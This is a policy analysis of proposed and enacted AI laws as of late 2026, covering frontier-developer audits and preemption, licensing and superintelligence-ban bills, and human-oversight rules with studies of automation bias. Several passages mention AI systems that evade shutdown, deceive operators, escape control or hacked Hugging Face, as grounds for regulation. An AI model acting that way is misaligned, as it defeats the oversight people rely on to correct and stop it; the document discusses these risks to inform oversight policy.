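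In response, the sponsors propose a second kind of review for the very large developers. An independent verification organisation would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate and whether the developer followed them. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would then have a week to give its opinion of it.

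The bill also tries to keep these judgments up to date. If the organisation concluded that a model's new abilities had made an earlier favourable finding wrong, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident, and would have to revoke the organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete.

This design is much better than a compliance audit alone, but its standard is weaker than it sounds. The organisation would assess whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and carried a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass easily. Most people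 would probably want to know more before accepting that risk, particularly if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the losses to somebody else.

The bill does not plainly require a developer to meet even this standard. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an organisation, refusing it access or failing to respond to its report, but not for failing to make a recommended correction. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could supply the missing requirement. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. In other cases, the bill relies heavily on publicity and on the developer's wish to avoid a bad report.

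Nobody can yet measure whether compulsory audits of frontier developers reduce incidents, because Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. For now, both the objection and the answer to it rest on reasoning about how companies will behave.

### When developers choose their auditors

Another objection is that an auditor who wants next year's contract will avoid offending the client. Rif Saurous of METR has described "soft pressure" of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its annual auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and would ban any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor would have to sign the report. But the developer would still choose the auditor, and the bill would not stop it from hiring a more agreeable one the next year.

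The rules for verification organisations are stricter. Each would need a federal licence and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report its sources of funding. If a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, it would lose its licence unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This would give organisations a good reason to record in writing any weaknesses they found. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the organisations were independent in practice and whether there were enough of them.

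Another clause weakens this discipline. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the organisation that had approved the model only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have feared, reasonably, that nobody would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt an assessor. Still, a careless assessor could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

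Evidence from another industry suggests that who chooses the auditor matters. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, officials assigned environmental auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment tested several changes together, and measuring pollution is much easier than judging an AI developer's safeguards. Still, the results support the suggestion California's experts made in November that the state might assign auditors.

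### Pre-emption by ceiling and by floor

California may not be free to adopt that suggestion. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could not require more in these areas than Congress had. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws that Section 9 targets.

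Under the July bill, California could not enforce a law that had the state assign each developer's auditor, because that law would impose an auditing obligation on developers. Companies could keep choosing their own auditors, as the federal law would allow. Illinois would also lose its annual audits, although large developers would have to hire a federal auditor every year instead.

Trahan proposed a different rule on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her new summary would change the clause to "floor preemption", letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. California's assigned auditors would then probably be lawful, and a developer covered by both laws would have to comply with both. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her summary would also expand incident reporting and require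 disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the text of a new bill.

A federal floor is harder to apply than it sounds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If California assigned auditors to companies but required an audit only every two years, its law would be stricter than the federal one on independence but weaker on frequency. The new bill should specify whether courts must compare the laws as a whole or compare each duty and keep only the stricter version.

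A less visible problem is that the ceiling covers more companies than the duties that would replace the state laws. Section 9 protects any company that builds an AI model, whatever its size. A developer with annual revenue of $600 million might train a model above the computing threshold but spend only $800 million on AI over three years. SB 53 treats that developer as large and requires it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not require a framework, because the developer falls short of the $1 billion spending test, and California could no longer require one either.

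The timing creates another gap. Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. The verification duty would start later still, a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation able to do the work. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, a state might lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, and nothing would replace it until March 2028. AVERI, which otherwise supports the bill, wants state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements are ready.

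The clause probably covers state laws already in force, because under it no state may "enforce" a covered law, and the sponsors plainly assume in their summary that existing laws would be preempted. A state could reasonably argue, however, that an existing law does not impose a "new" obligation. Some measures would probably survive in any case. AB 1405's register is likely to bind auditors more than developers, and the three listed areas do not include whistleblower protection or an emergency shutdown power. A company could still argue in court that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal scheme.

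The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over this provision. People still cite the three-year figure, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia objecting to it on 1 December because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 of the July bill has no expiry date, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

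Supporters of a ceiling want to avoid fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the same audience that differing definitions and requirements would burden smaller companies most. Using its own assumptions, his association has estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. It also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of AI law. The frontier laws listed in Trahan's summary come from three states, and California's and New York's are very similar, so the burden of complying with them separately is much smaller than the count of 131 suggests.

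Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, would have Congress match the strongest state protections nationally. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could settle any direct conflicts. This would give companies much of the consistency they want while leaving states free to respond to new dangers. Developers would still face the risk of a state going further, which a federal ceiling on state rules would remove.

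The Trump administration has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal regulation displaces conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Butler's group replied that the commission has no authority to do this. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill.

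Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, accepts that a good federal standard could displace state law, but he would reject one that stops states from setting stricter rules. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set a federal minimum. Unless the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act settle their differences, the next Congress may begin with competing Democratic versions and a Republican co-author who still supports the July text.

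## The case for permission before development, or a ban

Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to ask permission before training a model. Supporters of the strictest position would bar a developer from building or releasing a model until it had shown that it could control the model.

Supporters' main evidence comes from the developers. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, argues that AI executives admit they don't fully understand their technology and are losing control of it, so it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. His co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, says AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Food trucks usually need a permit before they can serve food, even if their owners have a clean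 safety record.

Another argument is the possible size of the harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies are in effect saying there is a good chance human life ends if they succeed, which he compares to Russian roulette. If he is right, fines and lawsuits are useless as a deterrent, because no one would be alive to impose them. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two people in the industry who support the bill, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

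It is hard to decide what would count as proof that a model is safe. Testing can reveal misbehaviour but cannot rule it out. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. A regulator who took the burden of proof literally might therefore never approve anything. Drug regulators avoid this problem by telling companies which trials to run and what results are good enough, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier models.

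Politicians and reporters often treat three different proposals as one. Approval before release would require a developer to get official permission before offering a finished model. A pause would stop development until a review system exists. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work, would be permanent, regardless of test results.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

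Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that resembles approval before release but would not require it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever it needed, which might include source code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not sell the system, publish its weights or otherwise give outsiders access. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

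The department would test how likely a system was to escape control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons, and would give the developer a formal report. But the bill does not let the department refuse a release. If the department found that a model regularly evaded shutdown, a developer that had cooperated fully could still launch it the next day. The bill also does not expressly require the department to finish testing before a release.

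Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The label is fair, since handing over model weights is a serious demand, but the prediction is too confident. The Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, covering licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also develop options as drastic as nationalisation, but Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these proposals, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

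Models already on sale would probably need to comply, because giving outsiders access counts as deployment. The bill puts weaker limits on models that stay inside the company. OpenAI might have had to give the department information about the research model in the Hugging Face attack, but it could still lawfully have run the same tests in July, because it never offered that model to anyone.

### A pause followed by licensing

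Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Despite its name, the bill contains all three proposals, and the pause would be the first to affect developers. According to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules and a model review process.

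Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that licensing would follow, with companies needing authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models and separate approval to deploy them. The department could also order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. As reported, the bill would have required OpenAI to get permission before building its research model, if the model was large enough to qualify. This requirement would close a gap in the Hawley bill and probably in the EU's AI Act.

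The sponsors' release gives no end date for the pause. Its length would depend on how soon Congress funded the department, the Senate confirmed someone to run it and officials finished the rules. A president could end the pause within weeks by approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished. The sponsors could reduce both risks by writing minimum safety requirements and a deadline into the statute.

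Sanders's earlier bill, introduced in March in the U.S. Senate (2026), would have paused the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would have limited the growth of computing power but left developers free to train new models in existing data centres.

According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain federal safeguards exist. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that this would give Congress time to write good legislation.

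The penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill are much harsher than those in any bill discussed so far. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Unlike the daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act, dissolution would stop even a rich company from operating.

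### What a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would catch

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the EU, developers of systems above the same threshold have extra duties, but under the pause they would have to stop.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4. These figures are twice and fifty times the reported limit. Developers have since surpassed both models. The pause would stop a company from building a new model the size of GPT-4, even though the public has used GPT-4 for years. The Hawley bill's limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would exempt GPT-4 but cover Grok 4.

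Existing products would probably stay available. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every chatbot now in use, and a pause on development would not necessarily stop a company from running a model it has already trained. It is less clear whether the pause would cover updates. Developers retrain models to fix weaknesses such as jailbreaks, and if that counted as development, the pause would leave in place the faults that worry the bill's sponsors. An exception for safety fixes would help, but a company can use much the same methods to repair a model and to make it more capable.

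Like the FRONTIER Act's threshold, a fixed limit also stops covering models of a given ability as training them takes less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model as good as GPT-4 would need 10<sup>25</sup> operations after one year and a quarter of that after three. A model as good as Grok 4 would fall below the limit in less than six years, because halving its total six times divides it by 64. Distillation could shorten this time, since the copy may inherit much of the original's ability without its operation count. A developer can also get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

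Counting operations is still a reasonable way to decide whom to regulate first, because a company can estimate the total before it starts and an inspector can check it, but it is a poor measure of danger. That might not matter for a six-month pause, but a permanent licensing system would need a way to cover small, capable models and exempt large, harmless ones. Under the Hawley bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The European Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities is more practical.

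### Defining superintelligence

A permanent ban needs a definition of what it prohibits, and the proposed definitions differ in ways that could decide a criminal case:

- *The Hawley bill* requires three things at once: the AI can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill uses this definition only to direct research.
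- *The sponsors' September summary* from Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system able to disempower humanity would also qualify.
- *Their release at introduction*, three weeks later, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

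The change from matching to exceeding could affect which models are banned. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that is roughly as capable as people across most tasks, so under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have quoted Brockman to argue that Astra was already illegal. The later wording would probably allow Astra, but it leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, and who would measure it.

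Crowell & Moring gives another account, in which the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when somebody tries to shut the system down. The sponsors list some of these abilities separately, as dangerous capabilities that the department would make developers remove. The distinction matters because the department would supervise the destruction of a superintelligent system. If hacking ability alone were enough to classify a system as superintelligent, the models that attacked Hugging Face might already be illegal.

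American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence would invite that challenge. Tom's Guide reports that prison terms would apply to people who violated the law recklessly, which generally means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. This standard protects an engineer who had no reason to suspect a risk, but an executive who had publicly warned about losing control of AI would have given prosecutors evidence of that knowledge. The bill could therefore discourage the candid statements its sponsors rely on.

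### Foreign competition

Opponents argue that if American developers stop, Chinese ones will overtake them and the danger will remain. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he had also told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general. Either way, his administration treats American leadership in AI as a strategic necessity.

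Casar's answer, in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, is to pursue international agreements, as the United States did during the Cold War. The bill would also make export controls part of that policy. Seeking agreements is sensible, but the domestic pause would begin before any other country had agreed to anything. Some developers have offered only conditional support. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down on similar terms.

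The competition objection is much stronger against a pause at 10<sup>25</sup> operations than against the ban on superintelligence. Supporters of the ban can reply that a country that built a system it couldn't control would gain nothing over its rivals. That reasoning does not apply to a model the size of GPT-4, which companies have run safely and profitably for years.

### Checking whether developers comply

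The pause would be easier to enforce than the ban. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, ten thousand chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days, and one thousand would take most of a year. A chip supplier or cloud provider would probably notice the larger project. The Hawley bill would have officials study automated hardware monitoring, which could help find the smaller one. American inspectors could not look for such projects in China without an agreement.

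Inspectors cannot identify superintelligence by counting chips. They would have to test a system's abilities, and by then the developer would already have built it. The sponsors' plan to supervise its destruction might work if its weights were stored in one company's data centre, but not if someone had stolen or published them. A system able to disempower humanity might also be able to stop officials from destroying it.

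The sponsors partly answer this by having the department monitor models throughout their development and stop certain abilities from emerging, including recursive self-improvement. That would let officials step in earlier, when a developer might still be able to comply. It also makes the list of dangerous capabilities more important in practice than the definition of superintelligence, because a department that waited until a model met the definition would probably act too late.

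## What human oversight laws require and whether people can do it

Human oversight laws let an AI system run as long as somebody supervises it. They restrict companies much less than a licensing requirement or a ban would, which may be why they attract broad support. According to a California State Senate press release, California's 2026 law against firing workers solely by AI passed the Senate by 28 to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14. Its author, Jerry McNerney, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans".

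Accountability is the simplest argument for these laws. A worker who loses her job because a program gave her a low score can't argue with the program, and her employer may blame the company that sold it. If a named manager has to approve the dismissal, both the worker and a court know whom to question.

A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads time cards and reports an employee as chronically absent. A manager who opens the personnel file may find that the employee was on legally protected leave.

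A person can also refuse to carry out a decision. A caseworker whose office wants to cut off 500 families' benefits may object, delay the decision or warn a superior, whereas software will usually process all 500 cases. California has protected independent judgment in medicine too. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

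All these benefits depend on the reviewer doing the job properly. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about a system once somebody is checking it.

### What Article 14 asks of providers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed of the main oversight laws. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include both systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what those people must be able to do. Suppose a recruiter is overseeing a system that ranks 400 applicants for a job.

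She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations. She might need to know, for instance, that the provider never tested it on foreign degrees. She must also be able to interpret its output. If a score of 80 means that an applicant resembles people the company hired before, she should not read it as an 80 per cent chance that the applicant will do well.

The person overseeing the system must be able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A single ranking seldom reveals a fault. If the system started putting every applicant over 50 near the bottom, she would probably notice only by comparing many rankings, so the provider may need to show her results over time as well as individual scores.

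The provider must also enable the recruiter to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how an authority could enforce such a duty. Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a provider could put a warning on the screen and claim to have complied. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the recruiter may know about automation bias and still accept the ranking because she has twenty minutes to finish.

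The person overseeing the system must be free to override its output or decide not to use it. Article 14 does not specify how easy this has to be. If she must write a page of reasons for every override but can accept a recommendation with one click, she will probably override recommendations less often than she should.

Finally, the overseer must be able to halt the system "in a safe state", using a stop button or a similar procedure. A ranking program can usually stop at any moment, but a system that controls the pumps in a water network may need to finish closing a valve first. An agent might have started jobs on other machines, and a stop button would be of little use if it left them running.

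Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. If legislators consider this rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

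The Act requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that works for hours without human input should therefore need closer supervision than a scoring program, but Article 14 sets no scale for deciding how much closer.

### The deployer's duty to assign competent people

The organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, must appoint people to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

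Article 26's requirement that overseers have "authority" and "support" is the most useful part of the European rules, because an overseer needs both to act on what she notices. But the article also lets deployers organise their own resources, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. An employer could give its recruiter 600 applications an hour, leaving her six seconds for each. A regulator could argue that she lacked the necessary support, but could not cite a numerical limit.

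The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 26's wording on competence, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but they weakened the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), companies must help their staff learn about AI but need not guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

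The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties, including both articles on oversight. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a particular type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. This exemption makes more sense for machines than for software that its maker updates every month. How long it lasts for software will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant.

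The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product-safety law gives equivalent protection. It can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, for those products.

### Other laws on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a simpler rule that has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. A law can also authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

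Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies have an incentive to add a clerk who approves everything. Courts have resisted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to cut off certain drivers was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. That December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

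California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", tries to address the clerk problem in the statute itself. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the output, using evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system and give her a person to contact.

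Under the law, once someone shows that an automated system played a part in a decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. This should help employees, who rarely know how their managers reached a decision.

But the reviewer may corroborate the output using the data that produced it. If the time cards were wrong, rereading them would only confirm the mistake. The statute also does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts lawsuits over the phrase. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

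SB 947 applies from 1 July 2027 and is narrower than the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would have covered independent contractors and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Legislators also removed a provision letting workers sue for damages and most references to "deactivation" (cutting off a worker's access to a platform), as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. A Californian driver who works as a contractor would therefore probably get less help from SB 947 than the drivers in the Uber case got from the GDPR.

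South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, recruitment and lending. Businesses that provide such AI must have people manage and supervise it, among other duties. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

Under a binding rule in Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, people can refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it significantly affects their rights and interests. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued a softer policy on AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as "implementation guidelines".

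The guidelines translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) divide an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Users should know what the agent does on its own and keep the final say over it. The guidelines call for further rules to define these categories, and do not themselves settle whether an agent may send a payment or delete a file without asking. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and can require testing or recalls.

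Two later Chinese documents are also non-binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that September's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary pact on agents. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the pact provides for agents to be cut off automatically when they behave abnormally and for users to have final control over important matters.

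### Which rules apply to frontier agents

Most of these laws protect people when an organisation makes decisions about them. They offer much less protection to a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into.

| Law or policy | What it covers | What people can or must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses and products | Overseers monitor, override or stop the system | Enacted but not yet applicable |
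| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Staff review a case on request when consent or a contract permits automation | In force |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | A reviewer corroborates the output when an employer relies primarily on it | Enacted but not yet applicable |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact uses | Staff manage and supervise the system | In force, with a grace period for fines |
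| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions with major effects on a person | The person refuses a solely automated decision | In force |
| China's May 2026 guidelines | Agents in general | The user keeps the final say | Policy guidance |

Article 14 will apply to a frontier agent if someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. From December 2027, an employer that used a general-purpose agent to sort job applications would have to assign an overseer. If the agent's developer did not intend it for recruitment, the employer might also take on the provider's duties. The Act would not require an overseer when the same agent wrote ordinary software or looked for security flaws, as OpenAI's agents were doing in July.

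In the EU, Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control. Human review could be one way to do this, but the article does not require it. South Korea's law likewise requires developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to manage risks and monitor safety incidents, but its explicit duty of human supervision is in the rules on high-impact uses.

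China's guidelines cover agents most directly, but a user's right to decide mainly protects the user. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and user, and the victim was another company. A user who wanted an agent to attack someone could approve every step. Protecting third parties would require rules limiting what an agent may do even with its user's consent.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

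The best-known criticism of oversight laws predates the current generation of agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people usually cannot do what such policies expect of them. He argued that a government could use a reviewer's presence to justify a faulty system and blame the reviewer when it failed. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

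More recent experiments mostly support him. In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one built to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, which suggests that repairing the software helped more than supervising it.

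Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found something similar with 528 participants who chose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 per cent of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand led participants to choose 13 per cent more candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job, which was useful but far too little to cancel the effect of the advice.

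Training may not be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor then diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped, but it suggests that trained, professionally qualified overseers remain vulnerable to bad advice.

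The way a company organises the work also affects how well people oversee AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to report errors. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts. An employer that wants honest reviews should therefore avoid making an objection more work than an approval, and perhaps should not choose the people most enthusiastic about AI as overseers.

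### When oversight helped

People have corrected AI systems successfully, especially when they had information the system lacked. The opinion piece *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* therefore goes too far when it claims that there is no evidence that oversight works.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score from a computer model to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the model display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had details from the call, access to other records and some freedom to disagree with the model. Unlike the participants in many experiments, they were doing their normal job.

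Experience also helps, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with advice from what they thought was an AI system. When the advice was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

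The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of using experts' time more selectively. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. In results published in 2026, the AI-supported programme detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for ordinary screening, without raising the rate of false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

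The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so its results can't isolate what the radiologists contributed. It does show that a system can direct people's attention without lowering the quality of the result. But the conditions were favourable, because the radiologists were examining a familiar kind of image, the hospital could later find out which patients had cancer, and there was no reason to expect the software to hide anything.

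These successes also fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But when the people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both. Oversight is therefore much more likely to work when an expert oversees AI in a field where it is still weak than when a novice oversees a system that usually outperforms her.

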